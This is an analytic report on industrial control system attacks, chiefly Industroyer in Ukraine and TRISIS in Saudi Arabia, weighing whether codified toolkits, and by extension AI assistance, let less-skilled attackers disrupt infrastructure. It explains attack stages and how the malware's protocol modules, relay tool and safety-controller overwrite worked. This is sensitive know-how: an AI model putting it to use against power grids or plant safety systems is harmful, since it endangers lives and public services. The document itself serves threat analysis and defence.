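# Industroyer, TRISIS and other industrial attack toolkits as a precedent for AI-assisted cyberattacks by less-skilled attackers

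## What does an attacker need to know to disrupt industrial equipment?

Industroyer and TRISIS are malware built to disrupt industrial equipment. Russian military intelligence used Industroyer, also known as CRASHOVERRIDE, to cause a short blackout in Kyiv in 2016. A year later attackers used TRISIS, also known as TRITON, against the safety equipment of an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and the plant shut down, as Cary and Cebul (2020) recount in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Both programs contained specialist knowledge that earlier attackers had to supply themselves. Analysts therefore expected such toolkits to let people who could not have written them carry out the hardest parts of an attack, and AI systems have since raised the same expectation. Whether that expectation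 is reasonable depends on what the specialist knowledge is, how much of it can be built into software, and how much an attacker must learn anew at each plant.

The targets are industrial control systems (ICS), which are the computers, networks and devices that run a physical process such as a power grid or a water plant. ICS are a type of operational technology (OT), which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its 2023 security guide as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment. Information technology (IT) is the office network, with its email and accounts.

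### One reading and one command

A water plant might have a storage tank that has to stay about three-quarters full. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level engineers have chosen, and starts the pump if the water is too low. The level rises, the sensor sends a new reading, and the cycle repeats. NIST calls this a control loop and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. The readings and commands travel in an industrial protocol, a language for control equipment, and many of these protocols are each owned by a single manufacturer.

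The same reading appears on a screen in the control room, where an operator can change the set point or run the pump by hand. A database called the historian keeps a record.

Suppose the sensor sticks at "half empty". The PLC will run the pump until the tank overflows. Plants add a separate safety system where such a fault could hurt people. This equipment, often with its own sensors and logic, brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit, in this case by stopping the pump. Full safety systems are typical of refineries, chemical works and nuclear sites. Engineers traditionally kept them apart from the control network, although some newer designs connect the two. Plants also have protection that doesn't rely on a computer, such as pressure relief valves, which a cyberattack cannot switch off.

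Cary and Cebul describe two ways an attacker can interfere with this loop. The attacker can send harmful commands, either directly or by changing the PLC's program, or can falsify the readings so that a healthy PLC overfills the tank. Either way, the operator may notice and intervene. If the screen goes blank, the staff know at once that something is wrong, so the attacker has to do the damage quickly. A false display gives the attacker more time, but it has to respond believably when the operator presses a button.

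Office security practices do not carry over easily to this equipment. An office can reboot a computer or install an update overnight, but a plant has to plan an outage days or weeks ahead and test every change first. NIST puts the typical life of IT components at three to five years and that of operational technology (OT) components at 10 to 15, so much of the equipment predates current security features and may lack even encryption or passwords. In OT, people's safety takes priority over the confidentiality of data. Hybrid CoE (2022), a European research centre on hybrid threats, warns that good practice for home and office technology is not sufficient for a physical process.

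This explains why people describe attacks on industrial systems as both easy and impossible, a contradiction that *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, 2017) discusses. Old devices that accept any well-formed command are easy to command, but getting a chosen physical result from them without anyone intervening is much harder.

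### Why entry is only half the work

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) sets out the standard model of this difference. It builds on a 2011 model by analysts at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which breaks an intrusion into an office network into a sequence of steps, and adds a second sequence for the attack on the industrial process.

Stage 1 is the intrusion, which follows the same kinds of steps as an intrusion at a bank or a ministry. The attacker studies the target, prepares a way in, such as an infected attachment or a stolen password, and enters. The attacker then sets up a channel for controlling the compromised computer, copies passwords and documents, and looks for a path from the office network to the control network.

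In Stage 2, which an ordinary office breach doesn't have, the attacker develops an attack that will work on this particular installation, tests it on similar or identical equipment, delivers it and runs it. Most of the development happens elsewhere, using stolen data, so the victim sees little of it and a long gap may separate Stages 1 and 2. To cause serious effects, the attacker may have to buy the same physical equipment the plant uses.

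An intruder who has finished Stage 1 at the water plant has access and many files, but may still not know which of the dozens of visible controllers runs the tank pump, what else depends on that pump, or what will happen when it stops. Assante and Lee illustrate the gap with two cases. The operators of Havex, a spying program, planted it at thousands of sites over at least three years and collected information about industrial networks, but by 2015 nobody had documented a Stage 2 attack resulting from it. The makers of Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, completed both stages in a campaign that may have begun as early as 2006.

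Cary and Cebul write that attackers in past operations have spent as long as seven months on a target. The figure is an approximation from one case, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. It covers the period from the first deceptive emails to the blackout, so it includes the break-in and any time the attackers spent waiting. It is better evidence for how long a campaign lasts than for how long attackers need to understand a grid.

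The model has one large exception, which its authors point out themselves. If the owner has connected control equipment directly to the internet, or if a contractor has already lost the relevant files, an attacker can skip Stage 1. Assante and Lee regard well-built control networks as easier to defend than office networks, because an intruder has so many layers to cross, and a direct connection throws that advantage away. (Both men had companies in industrial security, though this is not an argument that flatters the market for it.)

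### Five requirements

The two stages require both codified and tacit knowledge. People can write codified knowledge into software or documents and pass it on, but they learn tacit knowledge by practice and have trouble passing it on. This distinction helps in judging what a tool can do for a less-skilled attacker, meaning someone who could not build industrial attack software unaided.

| Requirement | Meaning | Codified or tacit? | Does it transfer between sites? |
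|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the network | Getting into the site's computers and towards the control equipment | Mostly codified | Widely |
| Ability to communicate with the equipment | Sending commands that the devices accept | Codified, once someone has worked out the protocol | To sites with the same protocol or product |
| Process knowledge | Understanding a particular plant well enough to predict what a command will do to it | Partly in plant documents, partly tacit | General engineering does; the plant's details do not |
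| Execution against safety systems and operators | Keeping automatic protection and staff from stopping the attack | Mixed | Only where the same safety product is in use, and then in part |
| Motive | A reason to cause harm despite the cost and risk | Not technical knowledge | It belongs to the attacker, not the tool |

Methods for breaking into one company's office network often work on another's, because offices everywhere run much the same software. Even the Havex operators, a capable group, used published attack code against known flaws for some of their break-ins.

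Of the things an attacker needs, the ability to communicate with the equipment is the one software can most readily provide. *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025), a white paper from the industrial security firm Dragos, calls software "ICS-capable" if it can read from or alter industrial devices. Engineers' own configuration programs can do this too, so the ability is neither secret nor inherently malicious. Wylie counted only nine malicious examples by June 2025, beginning with Stuxnet. The count excludes ordinary ransomware and researchers' tools, so it is a poor guide to how many programs could send a harmful command.

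An attacker who learns how one manufacturer's products work can use that knowledge at many sites, because a few manufacturers dominate the market. Ten companies held 67 percent of global factory automation in 2019, according to Cary and Cebul. The safety device that TRISIS targeted was in use at 18,000 other locations, but the malware would have needed changes to work there.

Knowledge of the industrial process at one site does not transfer easily to another. Two factories owned by the same company and making the same product can have very different control systems because their floor plans, local regulations and equipment manufacturers differ. In Cary and Cebul's example, an attacker who wants to burst a pipeline has to know how much pressure the pipe can take, where that section is on the network, which pumps feed it, how to make those pumps raise the pressure, and what safeguards could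 prevent the attack.

Green and colleagues, who coined the term "process comprehension" for this understanding, tried to overfill a tank in a small laboratory water system without the operators noticing. They had to combine information from the drawings, the PLC's program and the configuration of the operator's screen, and a copy of the program without the engineers' notes was extremely hard to interpret. One-way valves limited where the water could go. An extra sensor on the other tank sent its readings to a remote control room by a separate route, which would have revealed the attack. The researchers concluded that an attacker would have to repeat this study at every facility, even when moving from one waterworks to another. Their demonstration did not measure how different attackers would perform. It probably understates the effort, because they knew the equipment well and a real plant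 is far larger.

Process knowledge is only partly tacit. Green and colleagues say that people learn to investigate a plant mostly through hands-on work in real facilities and seldom from public sources. But much of what an investigator needs is written down on the plant's own computers, where an intruder can steal it. Dragos reported in February 2026 that a group it calls KAMACITE had mapped control loops across US infrastructure throughout 2025. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes such mapping as the collection of configuration and alarm files, and infers that attackers "no longer need to guess how a process behaves." That seems too strong, since somebody still has to interpret the files, and Dragos sells monitoring products. Still, the effort state-aligned groups put into collecting the files suggests that they lacked this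 knowledge and wanted it.

One person doesn't need to have all of this knowledge. Dragos' *The Complex World of Offensive ICS Operations* describes teams that divide the work, where some members spend years on one part of a mission and others contribute knowledge of chemistry or electrical engineering. A lone attacker doesn't have those colleagues, even with a good tool.

Some of Stuxnet's code was reusable, and some was specific to its target. An opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor divided it into software for controllers in general, software for Siemens products and software for the target centrifuges, and concluded that the underlying structure could be used against any industrial process. The general software might carry over, and the Siemens software would be useful at other sites that use Siemens products. But someone attacking a water plant would have to study its pumps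 and write a replacement for the centrifuge software.

To overcome safety systems and operators, an attacker must also account for how people respond. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, the attackers also jammed the call centre's telephone lines so that customers could not report what was happening. That idea came from thinking about how a power company learns of a fault, not from a protocol manual. Skilled teams can fail at this stage too, as when an error in the TRISIS code triggered the safety shutdown that ended the operation.

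An attacker needs a motive as well as skill, and many intruders who could disrupt equipment have no reason to. Assante and Lee observe that spying is often worth more to an intruder than destruction, and that criminals look for information they can sell.

### From nuisance to damage

How much of this knowledge an attacker needs depends on the result they want. Nuisance is interference that people notice but leaves the process running, such as a defaced control-room screen. Disruption temporarily stops the process or service without lasting harm. Physical damage means broken equipment, a spoiled product or injured people.

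At the water plant, an attacker with access can cause a nuisance while understanding almost nothing about the plant. To cut off the supply on purpose, the attacker has to know which pumps or valves carry it, or at least which computers the staff cannot work without. Damaging equipment requires much more knowledge: how long a pump can run dry before it fails, which alarms will sound, how fast the staff will react, and which mechanical safeguards will limit the harm regardless of what the software does. Assante and Lee similarly rank denying service as much easier than manipulating a process in a designed way, and being able to repeat the manipulation later as harder still. Green and colleagues judge that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to get beyond obvious disruption that operators detect immediately.

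The ranking describes what an attacker can achieve deliberately, but attackers with less knowledge can still cause disruption by accident. Ransomware can halt production even when the attackers know nothing about the process. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) notes that the scanning Havex did for espionage could make industrial equipment malfunction, and one copy reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown at a plant in 2014. Such mistakes tend to end in stoppages because engineers design safety systems to stop the process when something looks wrong. An attacker who doesn't understand the process is therefore more likely to cause a disruption than an explosion, though this can't be assumed at a plant with weak safeguards.

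Cary and Cebul expect attacks designed to work at many sites to be mostly disruptive rather than destructive, because plants vary and such attacks cannot depend on the details of any one plant.

Damaging industrial equipment may cost less than Stuxnet suggests. Bruce Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes an estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, because its makers wanted the broken centrifuges to look like a reliability problem. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed could skip that work, but would still have to know what breaks a centrifuge.

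## What did Industroyer and TRISIS automate, and what did they leave to people?

In December 2015 attackers blacked out parts of Ukraine by operating the grid's own controls by hand. A year later, attackers used Industroyer to cause another blackout there. Comparing the two attacks is the closest thing in the public record to a test of what the toolkit contributed, because the country, the way of cutting the power and apparently the attackers were the same. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (June 2017) connects both attacks with a group called Sandworm. *Detection Engineering in Industrial Control Systems* (McFail, Hanna and Rebori-Carretero, 2021), a study by the US research organisation MITRE, attributes Industroyer to Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence.

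Both times the attackers wanted to open circuit breakers. A breaker is a switch that can interrupt the full current in a power line, much like the ones in a household fuse box. Opening it cuts power to whatever the line feeds. Breakers are in substations, which change the voltage of electricity and direct where it goes. Staff in a distant control room open and close the breakers through a screen.

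### December 2015: people at the operators' screens

On 23 December 2015 the attackers struck three regional distribution companies within half an hour of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), co-written by Assante and Lee, counts at least 27 substations offline and says the true number was probably higher. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, puts the number at over 50.

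The attackers had entered through deceptive emails with infected Office documents. SANS and E-ISAC say the attackers had access more than six months before the blackout. CyOTE traces the groundwork to emails sent in May 2014, which would make the preparation about 19 months long. The attackers stole passwords and used the companies' own remote-access connections to reach the control networks. Each company ran its grid with a different management program, so the attackers had to learn all three.

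On the day, the attackers locked the operators out of their workstations and opened the breakers through the control software. Their malware could not have done this. BlackEnergy 3 had given them access, and KillDisk wiped computers to slow the recovery. Early press reports had blamed the malware for the outage itself, which is why SANS and E-ISAC stress the distinction.

But some of the work was already automated in 2015. The attackers had written corrupted firmware, the built-in software of a device, for the converters that pass commands from the control room to the substations. They loaded it onto converters at several sites in quick succession so that the control room could not close the breakers again. SANS and E-ISAC infer with high confidence that the attackers had tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. At one or more companies, the attackers also reconfigured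 the backup power supply so that the company's own buildings would go dark. SANS and E-ISAC came to think that the attackers flooded a call centre with calls more to frustrate customers than to hide the extent of the outage.

Ukrainian crews restored the power within about six hours by working manually. In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Lee and Conway credit operators who still knew how to run the grid without automation, and add that the companies then had to work without it for almost a year. SANS and E-ISAC judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their long study of their targets, ahead of their tools or technical expertise.

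### December 2016: software gives the commands

The second blackout began around midnight on 17 December 2016 and hit a single substation in the Kyiv area. This substation belonged to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity from power plants to the distribution companies. Power returned after just over an hour, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. Dragos described those affected only as "an unspecified number of customers".

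The preparation again took months. Slowik (2018), then working at Dragos, reconstructed it from computer logs in *Anatomy of an attack*. The attackers may have sent their first deceptive emails in January 2016, a few weeks after the first blackout, and they were in the office network by October at the latest. On 1 December they reached a computer connected to both the office and control networks and created accounts on it. Then little happened until 12 December, when they took over a database server with links to much of the control network and tried one administrator's password on more than 100 other machines. They addressed those machines by name, which suggests that they had already surveyed the network, although Slowik had no logs of the survey. Five days later they were copying Industroyer onto their chosen machines.

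Until that point the attackers had used hardly any malware. They relied on stolen passwords, the administration tools that come with Windows, and Mimikatz, a free program for extracting passwords. Slowik writes that the techniques would be familiar "even to a junior penetration tester", someone companies hire to look for weaknesses by breaking in. Industroyer did not make this part of the attack easier, and by his account the attackers did not need it to.

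The people who did this work may have had different specialties. McFail and colleagues at MITRE noticed that the intruders' behaviour changed once they were inside the control network. The intruders went quickly to the best-connected machines and had procedures suited to an electricity company, so the researchers infer that a specialist team had taken over. Slowik similarly thinks that the group behind Industroyer may earlier have developed industrial tools for Sandworm. Neither inference is certain, but both are consistent with an organisation that divides the work.

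Lee and Conway, who both investigated the 2015 attack, say that with Industroyer the attackers "could execute in 45 seconds" what had taken 20 people 45 minutes by hand. They do not explain how they arrived at the figures, and Lee runs Dragos. The attacks also differed in scale, since the 20 people attacked three companies and dozens of substations, while Industroyer attacked one substation. Even if the figures are right, the time was saved in the last hour of a campaign that had lasted between two and eleven months. Industroyer replaced the people who operated the victim's control software during the attack, so the attackers no longer had to train and coordinate a team to do that. They still needed people to find a way in and work out what to attack.

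### The parts of Industroyer

The Slovak antivirus company ESET discovered Industroyer. Its report, *Win32/Industroyer* (Cherepanov, 2017), divides the malware into two backdoors, a launcher, four modules for industrial protocols, a wiper and some extra tools.

A backdoor gives an intruder continuing remote control of a computer. Cherepanov regarded Industroyer's main backdoor as the core of the malware, from which the attackers ran everything else. It connected to the outside world through another computer inside the victim's network. The programmers had written that computer's address into the code, so the backdoor could work only at that organisation. The second backdoor, hidden in a working copy of Windows Notepad, was a reserve. Slowik, who had far more data a year later, found no sign that the attackers had used the main backdoor to deliver the attack. Stolen passwords and Windows commands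 had been enough. If he is right, the attackers did not need the part of the toolkit that was hardest to reuse against another victim to deliver the attack.

The launcher was little more than a timer that started the protocol module the attackers had chosen at a date and time fixed in the code, then started the wiper an hour or two later. All the modules started in the same way, so a programmer could write one for another protocol and add it without changing the rest. This made Industroyer an attack toolkit, meaning reusable software with exchangeable parts, whereas Stuxnet had been built to attack one plant.

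All four protocol modules were designed to switch breakers and similar equipment, but they differed in how much information they could discover automatically.

Two of the modules used a pair of closely related protocols common in Europe and in parts of Asia and the Middle East. Control centres use them to communicate with remote terminal units, the devices in a substation that pass commands on to the breakers. A terminal unit identifies each thing it can read or switch by a number. One number might stand for a breaker and the next for something that can't be switched, and the protocol provides no list of which is which. The first module, which worked over a serial cable, needed a configuration file in which the attackers had entered the range of numbers to switch, the connection to use and the name of the legitimate program to shut down first. McFail and colleagues found no explanation in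 the public reports of how the attackers got these details.

The second module did the same over a computer network. The attackers had to tell it where the terminal unit was, and Dragos saw no sign that it could find one unaided. But for some of the numbers, they could give the module a range. It tried every number in the range and kept using those that responded as switches. The attackers could therefore skip some study of the substation, but this meant sending commands to equipment they hadn't identified.

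The third module needed much less human input. It used an international standard for communication within substations, which lets devices report what they contain and label their switches uniformly. The attackers could give the module a list of addresses, but it could also search the surrounding network for suitable devices. It could then request each device's list of contents and pick out the labels for breakers and switches. Slowik calls the search blunt and exceptionally noisy, meaning that anyone monitoring the network should have noticed it. Still, this is the clearest case in Industroyer of software replacing knowledge of a site. It worked because engineers had agreed on common labels, which the programmers had to learn only once.

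The attackers supplied no configuration for the fourth module, which used OPC, software that lets equipment from different manufacturers exchange data. The module examined only the computer it was running on and looked for item names found in products of the Swiss-Swedish manufacturer ABB, so the attackers first had to put it on the right computer at a site with those products. Cherepanov and Slowik both observe that its code seems to come in part from a publicly available programming toolkit, which would mean that some of the expertise in Industroyer was already free for anyone to download.

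Dragos worked out two ways of using the modules. In one, the software keeps sending the breakers the command to open. If an operator closes a breaker from the control room, it opens again, so the company has to send a crew to cut the communications and operate the substation by hand. In the other, the software repeatedly opens and closes the breakers until the grid's automatic protection isolates the substation. Dragos expected the first to cause a few hours of outages, and the second perhaps a few days if the attackers hit several sites at once.

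The code also contained some knowledge of how a substation works. The attackers had prepared a second round for 20 December that combined the OPC module with the one for substation equipment. Slowik suggests this combination may have been meant to get around a safeguard. Some switches are designed not to open while the breaker beside them is closed, because opening them under load would produce an electric arc. Attacking the breakers through one protocol and the switches through the other would bypass that safeguard. A user of the finished module wouldn't need an engineer's knowledge of it.

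The wiper prevented an infected computer from restarting and deleted the files engineers would need to set the system up again. Many of the file types belonged to ABB's substation products. The attackers evidently chose them to match this victim's equipment, and the wiper would have destroyed fewer important files at a site with another manufacturer's products.

Cherepanov thought it very unlikely that anyone could have written and tested Industroyer without access to the specialised equipment used at the target. Dragos saw traces of two groups of programmers in the module it examined most closely, one that knew the protocol and another that fitted the first group's work into the toolkit. So the software drew on several kinds of expert, and a later user would benefit from their work without having to recruit them.

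How much of that benefit would carry over to another grid is less clear, and Dragos' statements differ. In June 2017 the firm wrote that attackers could immediately repurpose Industroyer in Europe and parts of the Middle East and Asia, and in North America after adding one protocol. Nine months later, Slowik (2018) wrote in *Industrial Control System Threats*, a Dragos report, that Industroyer as deployed could not affect sites whose equipment and protocols differed from the victim's. ESET went further, saying in a statement carried by Information Security Buzz that attackers could adapt the malware "to any environment".

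Dragos' two statements are compatible if one separates the modules from their settings. The modules would run wherever a grid uses the same protocols, but the copies from Kyiv, with their fixed addresses and dates, would have been nearly useless elsewhere until somebody surveyed the new substation and filled in new settings. ESET's version seems too strong, since Dragos pointed out that adapting the malware to a different industry would require more than a new protocol, because the attackers had shown no knowledge of any physical process except the grid.

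### The tool that failed, and what the attackers may have wanted

Industroyer also had a tool meant to disable protective relays. A protective relay monitors the current in a line and opens the breaker when it detects a fault, such as a short circuit, so that the fault doesn't wreck the equipment. The tool targeted one family of Siemens relays through a flaw that Siemens had fixed in 2015. It would have put a relay into a maintenance state in which, according to the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK, the relay stops protecting the line.

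The tool failed because its programmers had put the parts of each network address in the wrong order. The harmful messages were correctly written, but they went to addresses where there were no relays. Slowik notes that the attackers could not have corrected the mistake on the night even if they had noticed it, because the addresses were written into the program itself rather than a separate settings file.

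The error was elementary, though the rest of the work was expert, and testing the tool on one real relay over a network would presumably have exposed it. This is hard to reconcile with Cherepanov's belief that the makers had tested their malware on the proper equipment. Perhaps they tested the protocol modules and ran out of time for the relay tool. The attackers of 2015 had adjusted their methods to each of the three companies as they went along, and SANS and E-ISAC list this adaptability among the attackers' strengths. When the same knowledge was put into a program with fixed instructions, the program repeated its makers' mistake at every address on the list.

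Slowik concluded that the 2016 attack was intended to cause physical damage, after analysts had treated it for two years as a short and rather unimpressive blackout. In his reconstruction, reported by SecurityWeek, the attackers would first open breakers across the transmission network to cause a blackout, then use the wiper to keep operators from seeing the network's state and to delay recovery. They would also disable the relays, leaving the lines without protection against excess current when staff reconnected them. A surge at that moment could damage transmission equipment, and the outage might have lasted months while the company repaired or replaced it.

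On this view, the relay tool failed and the attackers reached fewer control devices than the hundreds they had tried to disrupt.

The evidence for the reassessment, which is the presence of the relay tool and the order of the steps, is indirect and allows other readings. Dragos wrote in 2017 that many elements of the attack looked more like a proof of concept, and expected outages of days at most, "not weeks or more". Slowik's own 2018 reconstruction listed the relay tool among the means of impeding recovery. But it would be strange to prepare a list of particular relays just for a demonstration, and disabling protection does little to prolong a blackout unless something then goes wrong with the equipment. The intention Slowik proposes therefore seems plausible. He acknowledges that it is much less clear whether the attack would have succeeded, because transmission networks have other safeguards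 that might have prevented the damage.

If he is right, the toolkit carried out the simple part of the plan, opening breakers, which requires a command that the equipment accepts. It failed at the more ambitious part, causing damage. For that, the attackers had to predict how the grid and its staff would behave during the recovery, and get the code, the targets and the timing right together.

### TRISIS: expertise in one safety controller

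In 2017, the intruders who used TRISIS directly attacked the safety system of a Saudi plant, which the podcast Malicious Life identifies as the Petro Rabigh petrochemical complex. Their target was Triconex, a line of safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. These controllers run programs in which the plant's engineers have specified what must happen at each limit.

TRISIS could replace that program. According to Slowik, it searched the controller's memory for the right place and overwrote the engineers' instructions there, which required a deep understanding of the product. Someone with this ability can make the controller stop a healthy plant, so the owner loses production, or keep it from responding to a real danger, so that nothing automatic intervenes when the pressure rises.

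The TRISIS attackers only stopped the plant, apparently by accident. The coding error that Cary and Cebul describe triggered the shutdown that a destructive attack would have had to suppress, and it exposed the intruders. The error in the relay tool at Kyiv had less serious consequences, because it only meant that the tool had no effect on the relays. Someone who borrowed TRISIS but could not have written it could hardly have found its error either.

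If the TRISIS code had worked, the plant would have kept running as before, because a safety system does not act while the process stays within its limits. To cause an explosion or a gas release, the attackers would also have had to push the process past a limit, probably through the ordinary control system, or wait for an accident. Pushing it past a limit would have required knowledge of the process, as Green and colleagues' attack on a laboratory tank did. TRISIS contained expertise in the safety controller it targeted, but nothing in the published descriptions of it amounts to expertise in refining or petrochemicals.

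Soon after the discovery, SANS asked whether TRISIS was an isolated capability or one piece of a larger plan. Dragos takes the second view in its summary of a later paper by Slowik, which treats Stuxnet, Industroyer and TRISIS as stages in operations that aimed at more than a stoppage. A good argument for this view is that intruders deep in a plant's control network who only wanted to halt production would have had easier ways to do it than rewriting a safety controller. We cannot tell from the malware what the rest of the plan was or whether the attackers had the knowledge to carry it out.

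Lee and Conway write that TRISIS had "lethal intent". Slowik writes more cautiously that anyone who attacks a safety system must either intend the loss of human life or be willing to accept it. His wording fits the evidence better, because the code shows which protection the attackers could remove but not what they would have done next.

TRISIS was much harder to reuse than Industroyer. Slowik writes that it fitted one specific variant of Triconex and was not portable to anything else. McAfee's *Triton Malware Spearheads Latest Attacks on Industrial Systems* gives 18,000 as the number of plants that use Triconex safety controllers, so the figure of 18,000 other sites covers the whole product line, and the number with that variant may be smaller. Besides modifying the malware, the attackers would have had to break into each site and work their way through to the safety equipment, which Slowik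 considers a substantial investment in itself. Other attackers could more easily reuse the idea. Slowik calls TRISIS a blueprint for attacks on safety systems in general, and the manufacturer ABB acknowledged that similar attacks could affect its products too.

### Which requirements the software met

The table compares both tools with the five requirements for an industrial attack. It covers what each tool contained when the attackers used it, including the parts that failed.

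| Requirement | Industroyer: software supplied | Industroyer: people supplied | TRISIS: software supplied | TRISIS: people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the network | Backdoors to keep access open, which the attackers may not have needed | The break-in, the stolen passwords and the route to the control network | Nothing | Extensive access to the control network, as far as the safety equipment |
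| Ability to communicate with the equipment | Commands in four protocols, with automatic discovery of devices in one of them | The choice of module and computer; device addresses and switch numbers for two modules | The means of replacing the program in one variant of one controller | Changes to the malware for any other variant or site |
| Process knowledge | How to interrupt power, and possibly how to get round a safeguard on switches | The survey of the network and the choice of targets | Knowledge of the controller, with none of the plant's process in evidence | Whatever the attackers knew of the plant, and a way to make the process dangerous |
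| Execution against safety systems and operators | Repeated commands to open, a wiper, and a relay tool that failed | The timing, the order of the steps and a prediction of how staff would restore power | An attempt to overwrite the safety program, which ended in a shutdown | A second attack on the process itself, of which there is no public evidence |
| Motive | Nothing | A state's decision to attack Ukraine's grid | Nothing | A decision to risk lives at the plant |

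## Why did analysts expect toolkits to lower the skill barrier?

In Dragos' *Evolution of ICS Attacks and the Prospects for Future Disruptive Events*, Slowik compared four years of disruptive attacks and used those in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia to forecast future ones. In the early stages of an attack, attackers increasingly avoided malware and other techniques that would reveal an advanced group. They introduced complex malware only at the end. This malware codified knowledge of industrial systems so that "nearly any computer network operations operator" could execute complex commands.

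A computer network operations operator is trained to break into networks and work inside them, typically for a military or intelligence service. Slowik's forecast was therefore about skilled intruders who lacked industrial knowledge. Other writers made a similar claim about amateurs, and that claim needs more evidence.

### Ordinary tools early, expert software late

The 2016 blackout fits both trends, since the attackers broke in with ordinary tools and kept Industroyer for the end. Some of the ordinary work that Slowik reconstructed was careless. The attackers used a 2014 version of a free Windows administration tool although a newer one was available, and they made little effort to disguise their copy of Mimikatz. Slowik thought that industrial attacks in general require no advanced skills for the break-in, but usually require some specialised knowledge for the final effect.

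In the slides for the same talk, Slowik (2018) contrasted Industroyer with the manual attack of 2015, which had needed a large team. The new malware, he wrote, "codifies specialist knowledge in software" and "enables operations to scale". Its settings files listed more than 80 targets, too many in his view for people to operate by hand. Only codification lowers the skill barrier, because it lets somebody else take the experts' place, whereas scaling lets the same experts attack more equipment at once.

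Together, these two trends explain why analysts expected the skill barrier to fall. If many people can do the early stages with ordinary tools, and software does the last stage, an attack needs industrial specialists only to write the software.

But the early trend toward ordinary tools is weak evidence of how skilled the attackers were. Slowik thought they wanted to avoid detection, and ordinary tools help because their use looks like an administrator's work. A skilled group that chooses simple tools still knows what to do when one fails.

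TRISIS fits the early trend less well. According to The CyberWire's *Trisis/Triton and the rise of malware built to kill*, Lee told an audience that the attackers' behaviour looked in many respects like "common pentesting stuff" and warned against imagining attackers as hyper-competent. SecurityWeek reported a more mixed account from the security company FireEye. The group had public and custom tools for the same jobs. It often switched to the custom ones, which a less-skilled group would not have had, when antivirus software caused trouble or at a critical moment, such as just before it reached the engineers' workstation.

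Attackers who know a victim's controls may not need complex malware to carry out the last stage of an attack. Dragos' *Living Off the Land in ICS/OT Cybersecurity* describes attackers who misuse functions already present in a control network, especially to cause disruption. The 2015 attackers did this when they opened breakers from the operators' own screens.

Slowik qualified the forecast himself. His slides say that nobody will replicate the exact attack of 2016, but that attackers will reuse its method. According to Threatpost, his later report on attacks that subtly alter an industrial process called such operations "complex and difficult to execute" and pointed to the attackers' repeated failures. But in the abstract of another talk, *Anatomy of ICS Disruptive Attacks*, he suggested that attackers could also automate part of the intrusion by combining these methods with malware that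 steals passwords and spreads by itself.

### Counting the public tools

Few people outside the groups responsible for Industroyer and TRISIS could study them as users, so FireEye looked at tools that anyone could get. Its *Monitoring ICS Cyber Operation Tools and Software Exploit Modules* (2020) used the number of available tools as a substitute measure of risk, because too few industrial attacks had been documented to estimate the risk directly.

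FireEye was tracking nearly 100 tools in March 2020, according to SecurityWeek's *Public ICS Hacking Tools Make It Easier to Launch Attacks*. Of these, 28 percent discovered industrial devices on a network and 24 percent exploited software flaws. The rest included tools for radio and infrared equipment, collections of reference material, and some malware and ransomware. Researchers and security practitioners had developed many of the nearly 100 tools to test systems.

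FireEye also counted hundreds of industrial modules for general attack frameworks, programs that let a user choose a ready-made exploit and direct it at a target. The modules covered more than 500 vulnerabilities. FireEye could not match 71 percent of these to public records of known vulnerabilities. It called them "potential zero-days" for that reason alone, although the term usually suggests flaws the manufacturer hasn't fixed. Most of the modules were for two commercial frameworks. A free framework had the fewest, but Help Net Security's *Widely available ICS attack tools lower the barrier for attackers* notes that these might be the most dangerous because anyone can download them.

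FireEye said such tools help because experts usually write them, so users can skip some of the learning or learn faster by using them. Experienced attackers also benefit, because a public tool is cheap and doesn't identify its user. A rise in the use of public tools would therefore not show that the users were less skilled.

FireEye added that successful attacks on operational technology (OT) "will normally require a high level of skills and expertise", and that the tools made it easier "to bridge the knowledge gap". It sold security services and advised companies to pay attention to these tools, so it had no commercial reason to add the caveat about skill. Its figures show how many tools existed, but not how many attackers used them or what those attackers achieved.

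Four years later, in *Attacking Operational Technology Without Specialized Knowledge*, Kempinski, Sciancalepore and colleagues searched underground markets and public listings. They found no noteworthy tools made for OT on three hacking forums, two in Russian and one in English. Sellers did offer access to industrial organisations, programs that steal information, and pirated copies of professional intrusion software. These would help with the early stages of an attack but not with the industrial part.

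Unlike the forums, the public listings had exploits for products used only in OT. The researchers found 228, published between 2008 and 2022. Of these, 137 were for software on ordinary Windows computers and 91 were for specialised devices such as programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Twenty-one of the device exploits used the equipment's own protocol and came with the code to run them, so the user had to supply little more than the target's details. Most of the exploits came originally from security researchers.

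The total overstates what an attacker could do at any one plant. Most exploits work only on particular versions of one manufacturer's product, and some require the user to write additional code. Kempinski and colleagues could not test whether all the exploits worked, and they caution that other underground markets may sell industrial tools.

### The argument in four premises

Slowik and FireEye started from different tools, but their reasoning has the same structure:

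1. Industrial expertise is the scarce input. More groups can break into a plant's network than know what to do there.
2. Experts can codify this expertise in software.
3. The software works at sites other than the one it was written for.
4. People without the expertise can get the software and run it.

If all four are true, less-skilled attackers should be able to carry out the late stages of an attack. *Two Decades of SCADA Exploitation* (2019) draws a stronger conclusion from fewer premises. It argues that tools for finding vulnerable systems, together with databases of flaws and exploits, make it simple even for people who are not "tech-savvy" to attack and cause damage. That conclusion does not follow, because the argument leaves out the process knowledge needed to cause damage deliberately.

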